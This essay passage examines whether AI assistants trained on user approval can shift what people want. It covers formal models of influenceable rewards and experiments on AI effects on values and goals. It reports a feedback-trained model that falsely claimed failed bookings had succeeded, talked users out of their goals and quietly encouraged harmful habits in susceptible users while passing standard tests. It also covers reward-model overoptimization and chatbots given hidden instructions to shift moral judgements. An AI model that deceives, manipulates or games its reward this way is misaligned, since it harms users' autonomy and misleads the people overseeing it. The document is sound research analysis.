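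All of these experiments tested reasoning or factual judgement. None asked participants what they wanted, a question whose answers can't be checked against a key. People might defer less about their own goals because they know something about them, or more because they would never discover a mistake. We can't tell which from these experiments. Shaw and Nave also made their chatbot fail far more often on such puzzles than a current assistant would, and each participant took part in only one session. Someone whose assistant has been right about a hundred practical matters has a better reason to trust it than the participants did, and may be less prepared when it is wrong.

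### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational". People follow doctors, accountants and satnavs for good reason. Suppose an adviser is more likely than the nurse to answer a certain kind of question correctly, and she can't tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong. She then does best to follow all of them, because overruling any one lowers her chance of being right.

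By this standard, participants in the first experiment were reasonable to follow the chatbot. It was right half the time, so copying all its answers would have given a score of about 50%, while people working alone scored 45.8%. In the third experiment, with pay and feedback, people working alone solved 64.2% of the puzzles, which made the chatbot a worse judge than the average participant. When people in this group consulted it, they still followed about 58% of its wrong answers. Whether the chatbot was the better judge depended on how hard people were trying, and they may not consider this when deciding whether to trust it.

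To defer rationally, the nurse first needs evidence that the assistant is more reliable than she is on this kind of question. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people can't get this evidence from talking to the assistant. They need to see how its answers turned out. For a career, that takes years, and she will only see how one of the ten jobs turned out.

Other people's experience can fill part of this gap. Thousands of nurses have changed jobs, and researchers can compare an assistant's forecasts of pay, hours or staff turnover with what happened to those nurses. Trabelsi and colleagues have checked models' salary estimates in a similar way. An assistant with a good record on such forecasts is better than most people at judging the means to a goal, and a nurse who rejects its salary figures because they feel wrong is probably making a mistake.

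She also has to know that the assistant is ranking jobs by her goal, not a sponsor's or a guess at what nurses usually want. An assistant can predict both jobs' hours and pay perfectly and still put the wrong one first, because whether school nursing beats medical sales depends on how much she values an extra hour with her children. She can't check whether the ranking reflects that unless the assistant tells her what value it placed on an hour.

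Suppose a good recommendation needs both an accurate forecast and the right priorities, and that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the other right.

| Who judges | Forecast right | Priorities right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| The assistant | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Assistant forecasts, nurse sets priorities | 90% | 95% | 86% |

The assistant is a far better forecaster than she is, but she would do slightly worse by taking its top recommendation than by deciding alone. She does best by asking it what each job would be like and ranking the jobs herself. The argument from expertise therefore supports deferring to the assistant about means but ignoring its ranking.

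This division of labour depends on her knowing her priorities. If her chance of getting them right were also 60%, her own ranking of the assistant's forecasts would succeed 54% of the time, the same as taking its top recommendation, so she would do extra work for no better result. On these numbers, the people who have the most trouble with a long list therefore lose the least by accepting its first item.

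However, the calculation assumes that she already has priorities that she or the assistant could identify correctly. If Ji is correct that people often don't, there may be no priorities yet for the assistant to identify, and so no way to measure how well it identifies them, even if it has an excellent record on pay and hours. The accurate answer to "what do you want?" would then be "I don't know yet". According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people become less willing to give that answer once an AI has offered advice, even when the advice is wrong and they could earn money by being accurate.

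## Why a system trained to satisfy people may change what they want

If the nurse doesn't yet know what she wants, a few months with a career assistant may settle the question for her. Scoring normally treats her wishes as fixed. But if the assistant can affect what she wants, it can raise its score either by finding futures that suit her or by leading her to want the ones it has already found. The second can happen without anyone planning it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, and changing what the nurse wants may be easier than finding better futures.

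### A model of changing wishes

Computer scientists usually model an agent that acts step by step using a Markov decision process. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a single reward function, which assigns a number to every step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

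Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption of a single reward function. In their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the person's ratings can change over time, and the AI's actions can change them. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
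- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

The same step can now get two different ratings from the same person, depending on when she gives them. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

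R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over H steps

where H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have. In such a problem, an AI could know all her possible wishes perfectly and still not know what to do, because somebody has to decide which of those wishes count.

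### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original self or leaves him there. These are his ratings:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
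| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob never wants to see this content, even if he became a believer, while Converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. The best policy for one is the worst for the other, so it is unclear which policy is right.

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step. Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content at −100, but by the second step he is a believer and rates it at 100 from then on. Over H steps, converting him earns 100H − 200, while leaving him alone earns 10H. Leaving him alone scores higher over one or two steps, but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). If the system plans three or more steps ahead, it therefore converts Bob, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

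The system could instead learn what Bob wants at the start and stick to that. This protects original Bob, since every piece of conspiracy content then scores 110 points lower than doing nothing. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his wishes, it will show him conspiracy content forever. If he lost his belief, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because a Bob who is still a believer would give the same answer.

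A defender of momentary satisfaction could accept the conversion, because 800 is better than 100 if the ratings measure how well Bob's life is going. Carroll and colleagues reply that this comparison requires adding up satisfaction over time and putting both Bobs' ratings on one scale, two steps that philosophers and economists dispute. Original Bob also can't protect himself by rating conversion at −1,000, because converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response.

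They also give an example in which the original self and the changed self would both rather the AI did nothing. The original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Because the changed self rates everything higher, the best policy for momentary satisfaction over ten steps is to influence the person nine times, which earns 185, compared with 50 for inaction. Someone who cares only about how satisfied people feel might still approve, but the AI would be acting against what this person wanted both before and after the change, because doing so made them easier to please.

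### Eight ways to decide whose wishes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an AI should maximise. They test them on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, a character called Derek has one greatest ambition, to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI could push him into becoming a poet, but he would then dislike the life. The table shows what each notion recommends for him and for original Bob.

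| Notion | Whose wishes count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Convert | Push |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Push |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his wishes develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
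| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider the right one | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could have | Leave alone | Leave alone |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as having no AI, and no other policy is better for one self without being worse for any other. A single piece of conspiracy content makes original Bob worse off, so only inaction qualifies.

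Derek's case shows that an AI can act faithfully on a person's initial wishes and still destroy those wishes. It makes him a poet because he wanted to be one, then keeps him a poet even though he rates every step at −10. Whether leaving him alone is better is a judgement, and Carroll and colleagues say that readers may object to theirs.

Of the eight notions, only the constrained one and ParetoUD leave both men alone without anyone having to choose a favoured self. They do this mostly by doing very little. In the five examples that Carroll and colleagues solve, the constrained notion always recommends the default action, and ParetoUD does so in four. An assistant built this way would be of little use to the nurse, and a tutor or therapist could hardly do the job, since people go to them partly to change. The comparison covers only eight notions, so it doesn't rule out a better one.

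But there is reason to doubt that any general formula could. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she does, and is glad to have had them. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Plenty of people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both. Distinguishing the two cases requires something else, such as a view about which changes are legitimate.

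Developers already choose among these notions when they choose a training method, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Both matches are approximate and rest on simplifying assumptions.

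### How far ahead the system looks

Bob was safe from a system that looked only two steps ahead, which suggests that short horizons protect people. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for problems with two reward functions, where the AI can cause an irreversible change from one to the other and nothing happens by chance. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will cause the change. Changing someone loses reward only once, while the gain grows with every step. A longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence possible.

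But short horizons also cause problems. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will use it and one that looks further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system with a longer horizon could learn to make people addicted, which takes longer but keeps them coming back.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively optimizes. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if its developers score it by the length of the whole session and keep retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving as if it planned the session.

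### What this means for a list of careers

Suppose a career assistant sends the nurse one proposal a week, and its developer trains it to maximise the number she accepts for a closer look. She wants daytime work with patients, which is scarce, so she accepts 20% of proposals. She would accept 60% if she wanted an office job in software, because the assistant can find many of those. Changing her preference takes four weeks of articles and proposals that mostly annoy her, and she accepts only 5% during that time.

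Over five weeks, the assistant gets an average of 1.0 acceptances if it leaves her goal alone and 0.8 if it changes her goal. Over twelve weeks, the averages are 2.4 and 5.0. The two policies break even at five and a half weeks, so an assistant trained on any longer period has an incentive to change her goal.

It could also make her less demanding. If she comes to believe that nobody will hire a nurse her age for anything better, she may accept almost everything on the list. This matches the example in which the changed self rates everything higher.

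The control test wouldn't detect either change, because each week's list would still depend on her current goal. But the system would have helped choose that goal, so she may have lost ownership of it. Her growing satisfaction wouldn't reveal that loss either, since the system was trained to produce satisfaction.

All of this shows that an incentive exists, but not that any product acts on it. For that to happen, the system must be able to change what people want, its training must reward the change, and the training method must be good enough to find it. Serving people's existing wishes better can also earn more reward than changing them. If better search would raise her acceptance rate to 60% without the four bad weeks, the assistant would do best by finding her the jobs she wants.

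### Models trained on users' feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training produces such strategies. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Talking users out of booking is close to the incentive in the theory, because a user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain that it wasn't booked.

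Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model talked users out of their trips instead, which is harder to spot. The filter reduced the harm in other settings, but no version worked best everywhere.

In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and consider their results important mainly because a few susceptible users may be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. In a third setting, where users asked for support for harmful habits, only 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them,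 while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can find these strategies quickly and that averages can hide them. It doesn't show how often real users would reward them. It also gives little support to the prediction about horizons, because training over as many as ten steps didn't make the behaviour significantly worse than training over one or two, though Williams and colleagues attribute this to an unstable training method.

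Evidence from real products is less dramatic. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much they use them (depth). After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight new versions and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day trial on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight raised engagement, with depth increasing by up to 19.4%.

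Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained to predict which replies people would find engaging rated its replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but real engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The version had become good at getting high scores from the reward model, but those scores didn't match what users found engaging. Meta then kept the share of comparisons won under the reward model below 65%.

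Nie and colleagues also decided against training directly on thumbs-up ratings and on whether users kept chatting. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them and wishing them a good night, so training on these ratings rewards flattery. They also tend to rate the final answer and not the clarifying question that came before it, which favours long answers over questions. An assistant trained this way could learn to give the nurse ten careers straight away, without asking whether she minds working nights. Meta still used both signals, but only to help choose examples for training.

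These results show that a company can raise engagement step by step with real users, but not that the users changed. People may have chatted more because the characters had become better company. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, an improvement that users and creators care about. Nobody asked users what they wanted from life before and after, and a week might be too short to see a difference. Experiments would need to measure people's goals to find out whether AI shifts them.

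### Setting limits on how wishes develop

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD mostly try to avoid influencing what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider avoiding it hopeless, because any system people use for long will affect what they want. They propose governing the influence instead.

Psychological research suggests that people partly construct their preferences as they make decisions. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although both figures describe the same outcomes. After choosing between two things, people often like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they were unsure beforehand. If this applies to careers, an undecided nurse who picks the top job on a list may come to want it partly because she picked it, even if the assistant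 has no incentive to influence her.

Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The nurse may want to have a quiet evening, earn a better salary, be a good mother and be useful to others, and a system can serve one of these at the expense of another.

Their model, like Carroll and colleagues', lets the person's preferences θ change. It adds her beliefs b and the form of the interaction m, such as the decision to present careers as a ranked list of ten:

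(x, θ, b) at the next step depends on (x, θ, b, a, m) now

Here x is the state of the world and a is the AI's action. Separating a from m distinguishes what the trained model does from what its designers decided about the screen. The system then tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

- *Inner coherence:* it may not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
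- *Reflective endorsement:* at the end, she must not regret the path too much.
- *Bounded influence:* her preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it may not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

Adding beliefs helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the numbers alone couldn't do. Converting Bob requires giving him false beliefs, which the fourth limit forbids, while nudging Diana to exercise needn't involve any. Reflective endorsement is a much weaker test because it relies on the person's judgment after the change, and Bob has no regrets once he is converted.

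Bounded influence is the limit most relevant to the nurse, because how she trades pay against time with her children isn't a question of fact. In the earlier comparison, school nursing beat medical sales if she valued an extra weekly hour at more than £1,200 a year. Suppose the assistant can shift that value by at most £200. If she starts at £1,500, she can't drop below £1,300, and school nursing stays first. If she starts at £1,250, a drop of £100 is within the limit and puts sales first. The limit controls how far her preferences move, but even a small shift can change which job she prefers if she was close to undecided.

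Someone also has to choose the £200, the baseline, the acceptable amount of regret and the standard for factual error. Kanwal and Tran concede that the problem has no determinate answer until somebody decides which changes count as improvements. They add that the obvious baseline, no intervention, is a bad one for a person whose present path leads deeper into addiction. For a tutoring system, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. Each of these choices reflects a view about how people ought to develop, and the company that makes the assistant may be the one to impose it. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the framework, which would require measuring preferences that nobody can observe directly.

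The best reply from supporters of written limits is that developers already decide what counts as an improvement. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings treats whatever earns a thumbs-up as an improvement, perhaps without realizing it has made that choice. Writing the limits down at least gives critics something to object to.

The nurse could set the limits herself so that the company doesn't decide them, but Carroll and colleagues raise a problem with this, using the example of a woman called Alice. Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If the assistant obeys the first instruction, Alice can't change her mind, and if it obeys the second, the limit she set has no effect.

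## What experiments show about AI's effect on people's goals

Meta's trials measured how much people chatted with its AI characters, but not what those people wanted. Several studies published in 2026 provide more direct evidence, because participants were asked about their values, moral judgements or personal goals. In some of the experiments, a conversation of a few minutes changed their answers. Some changes lasted at least two weeks, the longest follow-up in any of these experiments.

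### Ten minutes with a neutral assistant

An AI assistant might change what people want without anyone telling it to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas posted online and wrote advice on each. In one, someone has to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where they and their partner like living. After each dilemma, participants rated how closely 19 short descriptions of people matched themselves, as a measure of their values.

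The descriptions covered four groups of values. Openness to change and self-enhancement (achievement and power) make up personal focus. Conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others) make up social focus. The researchers first subtracted each participant's average rating, so that the scores reflected which values she put above others. They then calculated

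personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

where zero means that both sides carry equal weight.

Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

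Compared with the readers, people who chatted with ChatGPT increased their personal focus by 0.43 points, those who used Claude by 0.38 and those who used Gemini by 0.31, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. All the groups started slightly on the social side, and those who chatted ended on the personal side. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while ratings of concern for others barely fell.

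After the third dilemma, the groups no longer differed detectably. A typical session lasted 29 minutes, so the effect faded within minutes. About a third of the narrowing came from the readers' scores drifting towards personal focus, and the rest from the other groups' scores moving away from it.

The experiment compared the chats with reading AI-written text, so it would miss any effect of the text itself. The chats also took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think may explain part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option people's advice favoured, so the shift may not have changed anyone's advice. They suggest that the shift was towards personal focus because AI models lean towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

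Even a shift that lasts minutes matters if the person makes the decision in that time. If the nurse discusses a better-paid job with an assistant and accepts it in the same sitting, she may give status and pay more weight than she would the next morning. She probably couldn't tell from her opinion of the assistant that her values had moved, since participants' ratings of the AI's quality, likeability and trustworthiness didn't significantly predict how far theirs did. Waiting a day might protect her, if the effect fades as quickly when the dilemma is her own.

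### Chatbots told to change moral judgements

Other researchers have told chatbots to push people in a particular direction. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they chatted with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight chats, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. The other four were about harmless topics such as cats and dogs.

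| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chat on another topic | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the last two columns weren't statistically significant. Some of the measured effect might also have occurred without the chatbot, because it always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The average change after chats on other topics wouldn't show this, because those chats followed both high and low ratings, so the falls and rises would tend to cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. The figures for strictness come from only 26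 people, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the influence, but these ratings are weak evidence for that, since someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still like it.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change how people reason about right and wrong in general. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One applied rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, and the other favored whichever act produced the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

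In half of the dilemmas, the benefit of a harmful act outweighed the harm, and in the other half it didn't. Comparing each person's answers across the two halves gives separate scores for following rules and weighing outcomes. Right after the chats, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, and the other group scored 0.98 higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, roughly 60% and 75% of their original size.

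A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules than this group and 0.75 lower on outcomes. Those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on outcomes and about the same on rules.

Lyu and colleagues then asked participants about 11 proposed new policies outside the chatbots' assigned topics. They estimate that the rule-based chatbot made people more rule-minded, which reduced their willingness to vote for each of the 11. The policies covered abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination, among other issues, so the effect didn't follow party lines. The researchers attribute this to reluctance to approve any change that might break a moral rule. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect.

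The policy result is less certain than the result on dilemmas. It is the product of two estimates: the chatbot's effect on people's moral scores, and the statistical link between those scores and their views on policy. Only the first estimate comes from randomisation. People who care more about rules may differ in other ways that also affect how they vote.

The moral shifts lasted two weeks, while the shift in value priorities faded within minutes. This may be because the moral shifts came from deliberate persuasion and the value shift from neutral conversation, but the studies also measured different things. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues asked again about the same cases that people had discussed, so participants may have remembered their verdicts or the chatbot's arguments. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values, using new descriptions after a new dilemma. The 11 policies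 were also new, but people judged them in the same session as the chats. None of these experiments tested whether a shift carries over to new questions after two weeks.

That difference would matter a lot to the nurse, because remembering a good argument for medical sales would affect her view of one job, while caring more about pay in general would affect her view of every job she considers.

### Goals that an AI writes

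An assistant can also supply the goal itself. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), Chi, Rietsche and colleagues asked 470 American adults without New Year's resolutions to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word. Two weeks later, 332 of the participants reported what they had done.

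| | Own goals | AI's goals | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Feeling of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving it (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Acted on at least two of the three | 72.8% | 46.6% | |

Quality here means that a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. By this standard the AI wrote much better goals, but people acted on them less. An AI judge gave the quality scores, and human raters who checked 90 of the goals found a similar gap in quality. The gap in commitment was still large after two weeks.

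Chi and colleagues argue that people did less because they didn't feel the goals were theirs. Among participants with equal feelings of ownership, the gaps in commitment, importance and confidence were at least 84% smaller. The quality of the goals explained none of these gaps. Ownership also accounted for an estimated 32% of the gap in later action, though the range of uncertainty around that effect only just excludes zero.

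This is suggestive, but the experiment randomised who wrote the goals, not how much people felt they owned them. People rated their ownership of the goals and their commitment to them in the same session, and someone given goals she doesn't care about will rate both low, even if neither affects the other. The link between ownership and action is stronger evidence, because people rated ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. But goals that suited them poorly could still explain both low ownership and less action.

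Poor fit is quite likely, because the AI chose the goals as well as wording them, and it knew little about the person beyond one short reflection. Suppose the nurse writes mostly about her bad back and hardly mentions work. The AI might give her a precise exercise plan when she wants to leave her job at the hospital. She would disown that goal because it is wrong for her, and she might disown it just as firmly if a human coach had written it. The experiment had no group with a human coach, so it can't show that the problem is specific to AI. Participants also couldn't edit the goals, unlike people using an ordinary chatbot.

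The low ratings are partly reassuring. Ji worries about people who follow a machine's suggestion and believe they chose it, but these participants mostly recognized that the AI's goals were not their own. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 how far they had authored their goals, those with the AI's goals answered 36 on average, compared with 95 in the other group. However, they had just watched an AI give them three finished goals. A chatbot that steers someone towards a goal over several weeks gives no such clear sign of its influence.

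People also acted on the AI's goals more than their ratings might suggest. On average, they took at least one step towards 1.4 of their three goals, compared with almost two for people who wrote their own. Some people would probably have taken these steps anyway, but the experiment can't show how many because it didn't include a group without goals.

The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low general confidence in their abilities than among those with high confidence. Chi and colleagues point out that people who doubt themselves are also the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals.

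### Help with a goal the person chose

If the AI's goals caused trouble because the AI chose them, people should lose less when they choose their own goals and the AI only helps with the details. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help. In December 2024, 543 people in Britain each picked a goal, such as running a marathon or getting a promotion, and worked on it with one of five chatbots. The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people write their own. The others led people through scripted steps, and some added suggestions or feedback from GPT-4o.

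| Chatbot | Specific goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Steps and AI suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Steps and AI feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Steps, suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Feedback was the most useful addition. When a goal had no date or a plan had no clear trigger, the chatbot prompted the person to add one. Suggestions alone added no benefit beyond the scripted steps, even though most assistants offer ready-made options when someone asks for ideas.

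Commitment didn't rise with any of the chatbots. Average commitment was 0.26 points lower with the fullest chatbot than with the simplest, which would normally be statistically significant in groups of this size. But the researchers' test gives a difference of only 0.10, which isn't significant, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The drop in people's intention to act was statistically significant.

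Schimpf and colleagues offer two explanations. The longer conversations may have made people feel less in charge, or a detailed plan may have shown them how much work the goal would take. The second isn't necessarily bad. If the nurse drops the idea of becoming a physiotherapist after working out that it means three years of evening classes, the chatbot has helped her use good information to revise a goal. The trial ended with the session, so it can't show whether people were giving up on bad goals or getting discouraged about good ones.

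People seem to keep most of their commitment when the goal was theirs to begin with. Their commitment fell by at most about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.19 for goals that the AI wrote. These figures come from different experiments with different questions, so the comparison is rough. Chi and colleagues also cite a trial in which an AI coach helped people with career goals. After two weeks, they had made more progress than people with no support, but no more than people who had filled in a written questionnaire on the same topics.

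### What happens in real conversations

Participants in an experiment do what the researchers ask, but people at home choose whether and how often to consult an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic analysis that The Decoder described, looked at 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025.

The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to disempower someone, and they counted three kinds:

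- A conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance when Claude confirms that strangers are spying on her.
- The user could hand her value judgements to Claude, for instance by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- She could hand over actions that depend on her values, for instance by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

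Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had the potential to disempower the user. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, but under 1% of those had the same potential. When people let Claude make decisions or write messages for them, the subject was most often a personal relationship, followed by work and careers.

The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If severe potential for false beliefs occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 53% chance of encountering it at least once. In practice it is probably concentrated among fewer people, because it was more common when users were in distress or treated Claude as an authority. The rates also depend on the judgment of Claude models, which rated conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. Their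 ratings were within one level of human raters' in over 95% of test cases, but a model could achieve that while often confusing moderate with severe.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which users had adopted distorted value judgements.

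That last result is much weaker than it sounds, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Many people who regret something never go back to tell the chatbot. Someone whose values have changed, like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, may have no regrets to report, so the method is least able to detect the cases that matter most for ownership.

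In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the worry about training on users' approval, but Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings may also reflect a genuine wish to defer. Users who handed over their value judgements had almost always asked Claude for its verdict. In the rated conversations, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

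### What the studies leave unmeasured

Most of this evidence bears on the ownership test, and very little on control or revisability.

| Study | Test it bears on | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Ownership: values moved without any attempt to persuade | One more task |
| Teng and colleagues | Ownership: hidden instructions moved moral judgements | Two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Ownership: a chatbot's principles moved people's own | Two weeks |
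| Chi and colleagues | Ownership: people endorsed the AI's goals less | Two weeks |
| Schimpf and colleagues | Ownership, and revisability if people were rethinking their goals | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Ownership, and control where actions didn't fit the user's values | None |

None of these studies tested control directly. To do so, researchers could give the same assistant to people with different goals and check whether they end up with different jobs, investments or plans. The experiment on AI-written goals came closest to measuring an outcome, but it relied on people's own reports of having taken at least one step.

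The follow-ups provide little evidence about revisability, because they measure whether a shift fades by itself, not whether a person can undo it when she wants to. To learn more about both ownership and revisability, researchers could tell participants after the last measurement that the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds, and then ask the questions again. Participants who returned to their old answers would show that they could still revise their views, and that they didn't endorse the change once they knew where it came from.

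The largest gap is that the experiments varied a single session with an AI, while the nurse may talk to her assistant every day for years. Rahman and colleagues say that repeated shifts might accumulate or might weaken as people get used to the assistant, and Teng and colleagues say that effects over months or years remain untested. Adding up the effects of single sessions can't settle this, because a shift that vanishes within half an hour could vanish every time or leave a small lasting effect.

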